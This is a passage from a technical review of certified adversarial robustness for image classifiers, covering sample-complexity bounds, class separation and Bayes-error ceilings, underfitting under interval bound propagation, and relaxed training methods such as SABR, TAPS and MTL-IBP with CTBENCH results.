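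That calculation is for one simple classifier, but their main theorem nearly rules out a better one that needs less data. Suppose that the entries of θ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is m, the average of the products yx multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Given only those examples, a new input of class +1 is distributed as m plus symmetric noise, and a new input of class −1 as −m plus the same noise. The attacker subtracts m from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

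The attacker erases everything the examples have revealed about θ, which is possible only while the largest entry of m is at most ε. A typical entry has size √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d entries is about √(2 log d) times that. If n is at most ε²σ²/(8 log d), the attack stays within radius ε with probability at least 1 − 1/d, so the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d). With σ² proportional to √d, any learner therefore needs on the order of ε²√d/log d examples, which is only a factor of log d below the number that suffices.

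The proof makes no assumption about the learning algorithm or its computing power. It also needs only one perturbation per class, so the attacker doesn't have to know which classifier is in use.

But the theorem describes growth with dimension and gives little idea of actual sample sizes, so you can't use this model to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 needs. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, ε²σ²/(8 log d) is about 0.02, so the lower bound rules out no sample size, and the gap for the averaging classifier is one example versus five. In Gaussian models, more data can even increase the test loss of a robustly trained linear classifier, as Prach and Lampert mention in their review of related work.

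### Why rounding closes the gap

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of noise. Schmidt and colleagues designed a second model, the Bernoulli model, to resemble MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Every coordinate is +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite patterns of signs, and each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ.

When τ shrinks like d^(−1/4), natural accuracy is about as easy to achieve as in the Gaussian model, and one example is again enough. With 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the paper's formula gives an error of at most 1% if each coordinate agrees with the pattern about 73% of the time.

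Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, on the order of √d up to a logarithmic factor when ε is comparable to τ. At a radius of 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, no matter how much data it is trained on.

A slightly different classifier avoids the problem. It replaces each coordinate with +1 if it is zero or positive and with −1 if it is negative, then applies the linear weights. An attacker who changes a coordinate by less than 1 can't change its sign, so the rounding restores the original input. The weights from a single example then give a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1.

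Rounding works here because values between −1 and 1 never occur without an attack. In the Gaussian model, any value can occur without an attack, so there are no fixed values to round to.

Thresholding also helped on real digits. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer images to do well under attack. The original network could have learned the same thresholding, so fixing the layer only reduced its capacity. This complicates the case for over-regularization a little, since a restriction that suits the data can lower the sample complexity instead of reducing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are not close to binary, thresholding made no significant difference.

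### A gap that grows exponentially

Prach and Lampert describe a problem in which robustness takes exponentially many examples, this time in the Euclidean norm. The first d − 1 coordinates of each input are independent coin flips, +1 or −1, so they pick one corner of a hypercube. The function φ that assigns a label to every corner can be any function, such as a table filled in with one coin flip per corner. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

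An accurate classifier is easy to find because the sign of the last coordinate is always the correct label. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but it is hard to learn because it needs the table, which the learner doesn't have. This classifier ignores the last coordinate, rounds the others to +1 or −1 and looks up the label in the table, so it withstands every perturbation smaller than 1.

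The proof that this defeats every learning algorithm uses a single attack, which sets the last coordinate to zero. This takes a change of size δ and leaves the learner with nothing but the corner. If the corner appeared in the training set, assume that the learner gets it right. If it did not, the training data contain no information about its label, because φ assigns the labels independently. Any answer is then wrong half of the time, on average over all functions φ. With n training examples, the learner has seen at most n of the 2^(d−1) corners, so

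average robust error ≥ ½ · (1 − n/2^(d−1)) = ½ − n/2^d.

Prach and Lampert set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. Then n/2^d is at most 1/128, and no algorithm can average more than 51% robust accuracy.

For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, log₂ n is 15.6 and d is therefore 23. The hypercube has 2²² = 4,194,304 corners, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so robust accuracy is at most about 50.6%. To reach 99%, a learner would need to see 98% of the corners, which takes about 16.4 million random examples. Every additional coordinate doubles that number.

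A network could still reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set by memorizing the corners in it, but its robust accuracy on new data would be barely above 50%. This is the most extreme form of network B. Neither a larger network nor a looser loss would improve its robust accuracy on new data.

The result is this strong because φ has no structure. Changing one large coordinate flips the label half of the time, so knowing the label of one corner doesn't help predict the labels of its neighbours. If the learner knew that the label depended on just one of the 22 large coordinates, ten examples would usually be enough to find out which. Photographs surely have structure, although nobody knows how much of it a robust learner can use. The mechanism may still carry over to images: a faint feature makes accuracy easy to achieve, but the features that survive an attack are hard to learn from.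 Prach and Lampert also looked for such faint features in CIFAR-10.

### How many examples are always enough

Prach and Lampert pair the hypercube with an upper bound, this time in the maximum norm. Suppose that all inputs lie between 0 and 1 in every coordinate, and that some classifier is perfectly robust at radius δ. Then the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, reaches at least 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2, averaged over training sets, once

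n ≥ 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d,

where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up.

The proof first shows that two inputs of different classes must be at least 2δ apart, since otherwise a point halfway between them would need both labels. If some training example lies closer than δ to a test input, it must therefore have the same label. After an attack of size δ/2 on the test input, that example is still closer than 3δ/2, while every training example of another class is at least 2δ − δ/2 = 3δ/2 away. The nearest neighbour therefore still has the correct label.

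Almost every test input must also have a training example this close. Prach and Lampert cut the space into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides of length δ. The chance that a test input falls into a box without a training example is at most the number of boxes divided by e·n, where e ≈ 2.718. With 37 times as many examples as boxes, this bound is just under 1%.

The bound is too large to be useful for images. With δ = 0.1 and 3,072 values per image, it requires 37 · 10^3072 training images. Even if real images fill only a small part of this space, the number needed is still very large. Prach and Lampert estimate from the distances between neighbouring CIFAR-10 images that the data behave as if they had about 28 dimensions. In 28 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many images. They calculate that neighbours at a distance of about 1 would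 require at least 10³¹ images.

These numbers don't apply to learners in general. The nearest-neighbour rule needs a training image that matches the test image almost pixel by pixel, but a neural network can recognize a dog without such a close match.

### From invented data to photographs

Both lower bounds are averages over many possible problems (all vectors θ or all functions φ), so an algorithm that does badly on average may still do well on the one problem that matters. Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons their bound might not hold for real images. The noise may be much smaller than in the Gaussian model, or the algorithm may have built-in assumptions that suit images, as convolutional networks do to some extent. They suggest that stronger assumptions of this kind could help networks learn robustly from fewer images.

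A survey of 77 papers, *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), finds that robust models generally need more training samples than merely accurate ones, and that the number rises with the dimension of the data. However, it warns that most of the formal results concern simple synthetic distributions and rely on assumptions that are unrealistic for real datasets.

So the evidence on images has to come from experiments. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images. The networks needed significantly more images to reach any given test accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, natural accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. The reported accuracies are the best over several training radii and model sizes, so a single unsuitable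 network is unlikely to explain these results. But the experiments measured robustness against one particular attack, which gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) also reports how well such networks fit their training data. At a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) in the maximum norm, its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% accuracy under attack on the training set and 44% on the test set. The network's natural accuracy was 99.8% on the training set and 83.5% on the test set. It clearly had enough capacity to fit its training data.

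They then tried to shrink the gap with dropout. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes changes in the network's output, the gap in accuracy under attack fell from 43 to 26 points. Most of this came from a worse fit: training accuracy under attack dropped from 91% to 79%, while test accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. With plain adversarial training, dropout narrowed the gap by six points, but test accuracy under attack didn't improve. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean better generalization, and if data are the bottleneck, regularization would probably be a poor substitute for more data.

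The lower bounds hold for every learner, whether or not a verifier can prove its predictions, so they can't explain why certified training loses more accuracy than adversarial training on the same images. In CTBENCH at 2/255, the adversarially trained network kept 72.41% accuracy under attack, about 16 points more than the IBP network trained on the same 50,000 images. A better attack might lower the 72.41%, but unless it would remove nearly all of the 16-point difference, something other than the number of images must be limiting the IBP network's accuracy.

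### Whether an accurate robust classifier exists

The sample-complexity diagnosis can also be correct only if some classifier can be both accurate and robust on photographs. If none can, neither more data nor looser losses would recover the missing accuracy.

Prach and Lampert take human vision as proof that an accurate and robust classifier exists, because people usually recognize what is in a picture and small perturbations don't change their answer. This is a good argument against theories that make robustness impossible for any observer. Schmidt and colleagues argue similarly against an earlier impossibility result, whose bounds also apply to the human visual system. Human vision is weaker evidence about training sets, since people don't learn to see from 50,000 small labeled photographs.

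Yang and colleagues approached the question by measurement. For each image they computed the distance in the maximum norm to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distances were:

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual attack radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
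| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All of these distances are larger than 2ε, so the regions around images of different classes don't overlap. (For SVHN, Yang and colleagues first removed three of the 73,257 training images, which were mislabeled duplicates or extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photographs, also contained a handful of such cases.)

They then prove that separation is sufficient. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each class a score equal to its distance from the input, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. An unaltered input has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. A perturbation of size r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class's score can fall below the correct one's. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual radius.

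The theorem requires the classes to be separated, not just the available images, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish this. They argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, since they found none in the test sets. The classifier in the proof also requires the distance to every possible image of a class, which no training set can provide, so the theorem doesn't resolve the sample-complexity problem.

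Separation in a sample is also easy to achieve in the maximum norm, because two images count as far apart if just one pixel value differs a lot. If someone shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the images would probably still be separated, apart from near-duplicates. A perfectly robust classifier for the shuffled training set would then exist, but it would do no better than chance on new images.

Still, the measurements count against one well-known argument for an unavoidable trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution in which high accuracy rules out robustness. One feature matches the label most of the time, and many weaker features follow normal distributions with mean r for one class and −r for the other. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example overlap and that the conflict arises only when ε is at least 2r, whereas typical attack radii are far smaller than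 the separation between classes in real image data.

The opposing case rests on the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution. If 30% of the animals that look exactly like a certain picture are dogs and 70% are cats, even the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time on that picture. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that photographs lose information and therefore have uncertain labels, and that robustness makes the problem worse because a robust classifier has to give one answer for the whole region around an input. They model this requirement by averaging the data distribution over that region, which increases the overlap between classes.

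From this they calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. They report that the best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. If they are right, certified training had little room left to improve by 2023, and both diagnoses are mostly wrong about what caused the loss of accuracy.

There are reasons to doubt that the ceiling is this low. Ordinary networks reach about 94% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, so label uncertainty in unaltered images can account for only about 6 points of error. The other 26 points, approximately, would have to come from the blurring. But blurring creates overlap only between classes less than 2ε apart. An accuracy of 62.84% is typical of methods at 2/255, so the ceiling presumably applies to that radius, where 2ε is about 0.016. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 0.212 apart,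 about 13 times that distance.

The sample therefore shows no overlap at this radius, and the ceiling depends on how one estimates the distribution between the observed images. Zhang and Sun note that the true distribution is unknown, so Bayes errors have to come from estimates or bounds. A further difficulty for them is that the adversarially trained network in CTBENCH keeps 72.41% accuracy under the benchmark's attacks. If the ceiling holds at 2/255, a stronger attack must succeed on images that account for at least 5 of those percentage points. That is possible, but the work discussed here reports no such attack.

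*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers a weaker requirement, that the prediction hold for most perturbations instead of all of them. The Bayes error still limits accuracy, but the lower bound on the error corresponds to full robustness over a much smaller region. So even if the classes do overlap, the highest achievable accuracy depends heavily on how strictly robustness is defined.

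An irreducible error would be easy to mistake for a shortage of data. A large network could still fit its training set robustly, because the training images are far enough apart, but it would fail on ambiguous new images. Its training and test accuracy would look like those of network B. Only a growing training set would reveal the difference, because robust accuracy on new images would stop rising at the ceiling. A single network with certified accuracy clearly above 67.49% at the same radius would show that Zhang and Sun's ceiling is too low.

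## Whether bound-trained networks fail to fit their training data

Adversarially trained networks can correctly classify over 90% of their CIFAR-10 training images under attack. If networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) fitted their training images that well, over-regularization couldn't explain their loss of accuracy. The most direct test is to certify the training set, which Mao and colleagues did for networks of different depths and widths.

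### More layers, worse fit

One study used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255 in the maximum norm. Certified accuracy on the training set rose with depth up to 7 layers and then fell. Propagation tightness τ, which is 1 when interval bounds are exact, dropped rapidly up to 7 layers and then rose.

A shortage of training images can't explain this fall. Having too few images makes a network do badly on new images without making the training images harder to fit. If a shortage were the cause, the deeper networks should have fitted the training set at least as well as the 7-layer one and then done badly on the test set.

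The deeper networks didn't lack expressive power either. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so passing it through another layer with identity weights and a ReLU changes neither the output nor its IBP bounds. Inserting six such layers would turn the best 7-layer network into a 13-layer network with exactly the same certified accuracy, provided that the new layers are wide enough. Training didn't find this solution or another one as good.

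The result is therefore about where training ends up. Mao and colleagues attribute it to the constraint on the weights, because bounds start out exponentially looser in deeper networks and the regularization needed to tighten them lowers accuracy. The rise in τ beyond 7 layers fits this explanation. Deep networks could instead be hard to optimize for reasons unrelated to bounds, but this seems less likely, since ordinary image classifiers with 13 layers usually train without trouble. Mao and colleagues do not report results for standard or adversarially trained networks of the same depths, which would have settled the question.

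The paper measured certified accuracy with IBP alone. Proofs that IBP missed are unlikely to explain why the deepest networks look worse, because τ rises and tighter bounds should miss fewer proofs. Training used randomly shifted copies of the images, and the paper doesn't state whether the shifts were on during the measurement. Leaving them on would probably affect the level of the curve more than its shape.

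### More neurons, slightly better fit

In the second experiment, the networks had 0.5 to 16 times the width of the usual 7-layer network. Training-set certified accuracy rose with every increase in width, though by progressively smaller amounts, while τ gradually fell. The usual network in CTBENCH already has over 10 million parameters, or more than 200 for each CIFAR-10 training image, and making it 16 times as wide multiplies the number of weights in most layers by 256. A network with standard training would need far fewer parameters to fit 50,000 images. IBP training still benefits from the extra width, which suggests that its constraint makes much of a network's capacity unusable.

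Widening the networks improved test-set results only slightly. Mao and colleagues certified these networks with the complete verifier MN-BaB, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. SABR applies IBP to smaller boxes. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Width | Certified test accuracy, IBP | Certified test accuracy, SABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1× → 4× | 98.10% → 98.23% | 98.20% → 98.32% |
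| MNIST, 0.3 | 1× → 4× | 93.26% → 93.35% | 93.38% → 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1× → 2× | 55.85% → 56.18% | 62.84% → 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1× → 2× | 34.17% → 33.98% | 34.12% → 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1× → 2× | 19.46% → 19.92% | 21.21% → 21.36% |

Mao and colleagues write that increasing width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but certified accuracy fell by 0.19 points for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Some of the gains may also be due to chance. For IBP at 2/255, the standard deviation between seeds in CTBENCH was 0.68 points, about twice the gain of 0.33. Still, improvements of this size are comparable to several years of progress in training methods.

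The largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from IBP-R, a form of adversarial training that uses IBP bounds only as a weak regularizer. At 2/255, doubling the width raised its certified accuracy from 60.87% to 62.03% and its natural accuracy from 78.43% to 80.46%. This is slightly at odds with the over-regularization diagnosis. If width helps by relieving the constraint, plain IBP should gain the most because its constraint is the strictest, yet it gained the least at this radius. Perhaps its constraint is so strict that doubling the width barely relieves it, or perhaps IBP-R improved simply because larger networks tend to perform better.

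### Overfitting in the same kind of network

For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained networks with published settings, and these networks often overfitted strongly. To make training and validation performance roughly match, they added an L1 penalty to the loss, which is a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A network can overfit in this way and still underfit. The constraint limits how many training images the network can get right, but the network can still get some of them right by adapting to their individual details, which doesn't help with new images.

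To find out whether real networks have both problems, one would need certified accuracy on both sets for the same network, from the same verifier. The two papers contain the following:

| Networks | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, 3 to 13 layers, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | certified by IBP, shown as a curve | no figures by depth |
| IBP, 0.5 to 16 times the usual width, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | certified by IBP, shown as a curve | certified by MN-BaB, for 1 and 2 times the width |
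| CTBENCH, published settings | strong overfitting, no figures | figures quoted from earlier papers |
| CTBENCH, tuned settings | rough match with validation, no figures | certified mainly by MN-BaB |

Neither paper gives a number for certified accuracy on the training set, so neither gives a certified generalization gap for IBP, SABR or MTL-IBP, which mixes the IBP loss with an adversarial one. This is a serious omission from the evidence. Mao and colleagues certified the training set in their depth and width experiments, so adding one test-set curve from the same verifier would have shown the gap.

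The tuned settings still allow a rough estimate of how often the networks fail on training images. At 2/255, the IBP network in CTBENCH certified 55.99% of the test images. If its training performance was similar, it failed to certify more than 40% of its training images. The L1 penalty may have caused some of those failures. At 8/255, the chosen penalty was zero for every certified method, and the IBP network certified only 35.28% of the test images. If training and validation performance were similar there too, the network failed to certify nearly two thirds of its training images without any L1 penalty.

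However, it is uncertain how far the match can be trusted. For IBP, the chosen penalty had the highest certified accuracy, or tied for it, in all five settings, so high accuracy may have guided the choice as much as the match did. The validation images also appear to be the same ones on which CTBENCH reports its results.

The sizes of the chosen penalties are informative in themselves. A method that already regularizes strongly should need little additional regularization:

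| Dataset and radius | Adversarial training | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

(L1 weights in millionths.)

Adversarial training needed a penalty at least five times as large as IBP's in four of the settings, and in the fifth, IBP needed none. MTL-IBP needed as large a penalty as adversarial training on MNIST at radius 0.1 and on TinyImageNet. In both cases, the IBP loss made up only a few percent of MTL-IBP's mixture of losses, so the method was close to adversarial training. At the larger radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where IBP's share was half, MTL-IBP needed no larger a penalty than plain IBP. This pattern suggests that the IBP loss has a substantial regularizing effect. It also suggests that the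 strong overfitting in published networks was worst for methods that rely little on IBP, although CTBENCH doesn't break it down by method.

The penalty did little to improve the certified test accuracy of IBP-trained networks. Compared with no penalty, the chosen penalty raised it by 0.05 and 0.26 points on MNIST, 0.54 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.78 points on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even the smallest penalty lowered it by 0.92 points. Reducing any overfitting this way therefore gained less than a point. This doesn't prove that the train-test gap was harmless, because a penalty can close the gap by worsening the fit to the training data, as dropout largely did for adversarially trained networks.

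TinyImageNet is the only dataset where natural accuracy also clearly rose, from 25.68% without the penalty to 26.77% with it. It has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data would probably show up there first.

Poor tuning may account for part of the underfitting as well as the overfitting. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the L1 weight, the learning rate, the warm-up schedule and other settings. For most methods, the search found better combinations of natural and certified accuracy than earlier papers had reported. A network may therefore fit its training set badly because of its settings rather than its training method.

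### Neurons that switch off

IBP training also deactivates neurons. If the interval entering a ReLU is [−3, −1], the output is zero for every allowed perturbation and adds no width to the next layer's bounds, whereas the interval [1, 3] passes through at full width. Deactivating neurons is therefore an easy way to lower the IBP loss, but it is hard to reverse because a neuron that is inactive for every image gets no gradient.

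CTBENCH measures *model utilization*, the share of neurons that are active on unaltered images. With standard training, about 43% of neurons are active on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. Low utilization might explain how a network with 10 million parameters can fail to fit 50,000 images, since many of those parameters would have no effect.

The results on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 fit this idea. MTL-IBP and TAPS, which uses IBP for the first layers and an attack for the rest, kept more neurons active than plain IBP and had slightly higher natural and certified accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, though, TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active neurons than IBP but were still more accurate. Their natural accuracies were 99.16% and 99.18%, against 98.87% for IBP, and their certified accuracies were 98.52% and 98.37%, against 98.26%. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods activated more neurons at the larger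 radius, which Mao and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

Utilization is a poor measure of wasted capacity. Only neurons that are off for every image are wasted, and the average doesn't distinguish them from neurons that the network uses for some kinds of image but not others. An easy task may also need few active neurons, which would explain the results on MNIST at 0.1.

### A proof that IBP training can fit perfectly

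Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that IBP training can reach zero training error, meaning that IBP certifies every training image. The looseness of the bounds then no longer matters for the training set, because robust accuracy on it is also 100%.

Their theorem covers two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Training changes only the hidden weights, which start as random normal numbers. The output weights are fixed at random values of +1 or −1. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The images must differ enough that no perturbed version of one is a multiple of a perturbed version of another. Under these conditions, training succeeds with high probability if the radius is small enough and the hidden layer is wide enough.

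The proof compares how long training takes with how long the analysis stays valid. As long as every neuron's weights stay close to their starting values, the IBP loss falls exponentially. After time t, each neuron's weights have moved by at most nt/√m, where n is the number of images and m is the width, so the analysis stays valid for a time that grows like √m. The training time depends on the starting loss. In standard training, the bound on this loss doesn't grow with the width, so the analysis always stays valid for long enough if the network is wide enough.

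Under IBP, the bound on the starting loss contains a term that grows like ε√m. The network's output is a sum over m neurons divided by √m. The neurons' values have random signs and mostly cancel, but the radii of their intervals add up, so the width of the output interval grows like √m. The time needed and the time available both grow like √m, so only a small radius ε ensures success, and making the network wider no longer does. The loose bounds that dense random weights produce limit the theorem, just as they appear to limit the deeper networks on CIFAR-10.

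The radius has to be extremely small, because its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/(d^2.5·n³), where d is the number of values per image and n is the number of images. For 50,000 images of 3,072 values, this is about 10⁻²³. The limit also includes a factor for how distinct the images are, but even with that factor at its largest possible value, the radius is around 10⁻¹⁶ or less, ignoring constants. By comparison, the smaller of the usual CIFAR-10 radii is about 0.008.

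IBP training may still succeed at realistic radii, because the theorem gives only sufficient conditions, and bounds of this kind are usually far too pessimistic. At radius zero, which amounts to standard training, the same analysis requires a width that grows with the eighth power of the number of images, while ordinary networks fit their training sets with far fewer neurons.

Wang and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to distinguish the MNIST digits 2 and 5. IBP training produced more training errors than standard training at the same width. At a radius of 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fit in their GPU's memory. At larger radii, the networks did little better than guessing on their training images.

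This is severe underfitting on an easy task, but the set-up probably caused much of it. The radius was fixed from the first step, whereas practical methods raise it slowly from zero. In CTBENCH, a seven-layer network trained with IBP reached 98.26% certified accuracy on test images of all ten digits at a radius of 0.1, two and a half times the radius in this experiment. It must have fitted nearly all its training images too, unless it did worse on them than on new ones. Bound-based training therefore doesn't always underfit, and the large training errors implied by CTBENCH's results are specific to harder data such as CIFAR-10.

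## What happens when the regularization is relaxed

If interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a network from fitting CIFAR-10 by constraining its weights, weakening that constraint should make the network more accurate. Several methods keep interval bounds in the training loss but reduce their influence. Their results test this prediction, although the methods were designed to train better networks. Relaxing IBP raises both natural and certified accuracy by a lot at small radii, but at large radii it raises natural accuracy somewhat and certified accuracy hardly at all.

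### Three ways to weaken the interval bounds

Let L_IBP(x, r) be the loss that IBP computes for a box of radius r around the image x. Plain IBP training minimizes L_IBP(x, ε). Adversarial training minimizes L_adv, the loss at the worst point x′ that an attack finds in the same box. The true worst-case loss lies between L_adv and L_IBP(x, ε), and the relaxed methods are meant to approximate it more closely.

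SABR, which Müller and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies IBP to a smaller box around the attack point:

L_SABR = L_IBP(x′, λε).

The parameter λ sets the strength of the regularization. At λ = 1 the method is plain IBP, and at λ = 0 the small box shrinks to a point, leaving only adversarial training. The small box has to stay inside the large one, so its centre can be at most (1 − λ)ε from the original image. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals at every ReLU by a constant factor, which weakens the regularization further.

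MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues (2024), keeps the full box but gives it less weight:

L_MTL = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP(x, ε).

Here α sets the strength, from 0 for adversarial training to 1 for plain IBP.

TAPS splits the network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂. IBP passes the full box through f₁, which gives a box B of possible hidden values, and an attack then searches B for the point that is worst for f₂:

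L_TAPS = max L(f₂(z)) over z in B, as far as the attack can find it.

Assigning more layers to f₂ weakens the constraint. The error of interval bounds grows exponentially with depth, so stopping the bounds a few layers early removes much of this error. The remaining error makes the loss too high, while the attack makes it too low, so the two partly cancel. STAPS combines the two ideas by starting TAPS from SABR's small box.

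The small network with the margin h₁ − h₂ + 1 shows the difference. At the input (2, 1) with ε = 1, the true worst margin was 1 and the IBP bound was −1, giving losses of 0.31 and 1.31. SABR's attack lowers x₂, since only x₂ affects the margin there. With λ = 0.5, the small box can be centred on (2, 0.5). There h₁ ranges from 1.5 to 3.5 and h₂ from 0.5 to 2.5, so the bound on the margin is 1.5 − 2.5 + 1 = 0 and the loss is 0.69. In general, the bound is 1 − 2λ. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.31 + α, where α is the part that comes from loose bounds. TAPS doesn't help here because the hidden box allows h₁ = 1 together with h₂ = 3, and an attack on the last layer finds that impossible combination just as IBP does. TAPS can help only if f₂ has several layers whose errors it avoids.

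None of the three losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

### Shrinking SABR's box

The cleanest test of over-regularization is to vary λ while keeping the dataset, architecture and radius fixed. Mao and colleagues did this in their study of IBP training, using the usual seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As they lowered λ from 1, propagation tightness τ fell sharply, and natural and certified accuracy both rose. Both kept rising until λ reached 0.4, where τ dropped below 0.5. The verifier had 200 seconds per image, and with more time the joint improvement might continue to a smaller λ.

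Relaxing the regularization should raise both accuracies if the network is over-regularized, but leave test accuracy flat or lower it if there are too few training images. Mao and colleagues report no training accuracy for the sweep, so the gain could also come from a smaller generalization gap. But weaker constraints usually widen that gap, so a better fit is the more likely explanation.

Moving more ReLU layers from the interval part of STAPS to the attack part also reduced tightness and raised both accuracies. The changes were smaller than with SABR because STAPS with no layers in the attack part is SABR, which already regularizes less than plain IBP.

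Mao and colleagues also trained a three-layer network with SABR at three values of λ and many radii ε, which separates the size of the box in the loss from the robustness that the network is supposed to have. Tightness depended mainly on λε, the radius of the box that IBP processes, and much less on ε itself. For example, λ = 0.4 at ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.1 at ε = 8/255 both give a box of radius 0.8/255, so the two networks should be similarly tight, although the second has to withstand changes four times as large. The pattern was the same on MNIST, except at radii above 0.2.

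The tightness of the interval bounds depends on how the loss is built, not on ε. It would depend on ε if robustness itself required tight bounds, so this is the most direct evidence that the networks are regularized more than robustness requires.

### Tightness and accuracy across methods

Mao and colleagues also compared five training methods on one small four-layer network. COLT, a certified training method, uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R gives them little weight.

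| Method | Radius | τ | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
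| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

(The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so small differences between methods may reflect different settings or verifiers.)

At both radii, tighter networks had lower natural accuracy. The two loosest certified methods had the highest certified accuracy at 2/255, where IBP was more than 10 points behind IBP-R, but the two tightest had the highest at 8/255. The bounds of a network with τ = 0.124 are evidently too loose for many proofs at the larger radius.

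Some tightness seems useful even at 2/255. COLT has no interval bounds in its loss, yet it was nine times as tight as adversarial training. IBP-R was even tighter and certified slightly more images than COLT.

In the bottom two rows, differences in τ do not match differences in natural accuracy. At 8/255, SABR and IBP were almost equally tight and certified almost the same number of images, yet SABR's natural accuracy was 6 points higher. At 2/255, IBP-R was nearly four times as tight as COLT, but its natural accuracy was only 0.2 points lower. Either τ misses much of what the interval loss does to a network, or the relation between tightness and accuracy is very steep when τ is near 1 and flat when it is near 0.

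### The comparison with equal tuning

Comparisons that mix results from different papers often favour the newest method, because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baselines. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained all the methods with one code base, one architecture and the same tuning effort. They report the following percentages for CIFAR-10, where "attacked" means accuracy under the benchmark's attacks:

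| Method | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 49.96 | 35.25 | 35.69 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 66.09 | 51.49 | 35.11 | 35.54 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |
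| Adversarial training | 88.67 | – | 72.41 | 78.71 | – | 35.93 |

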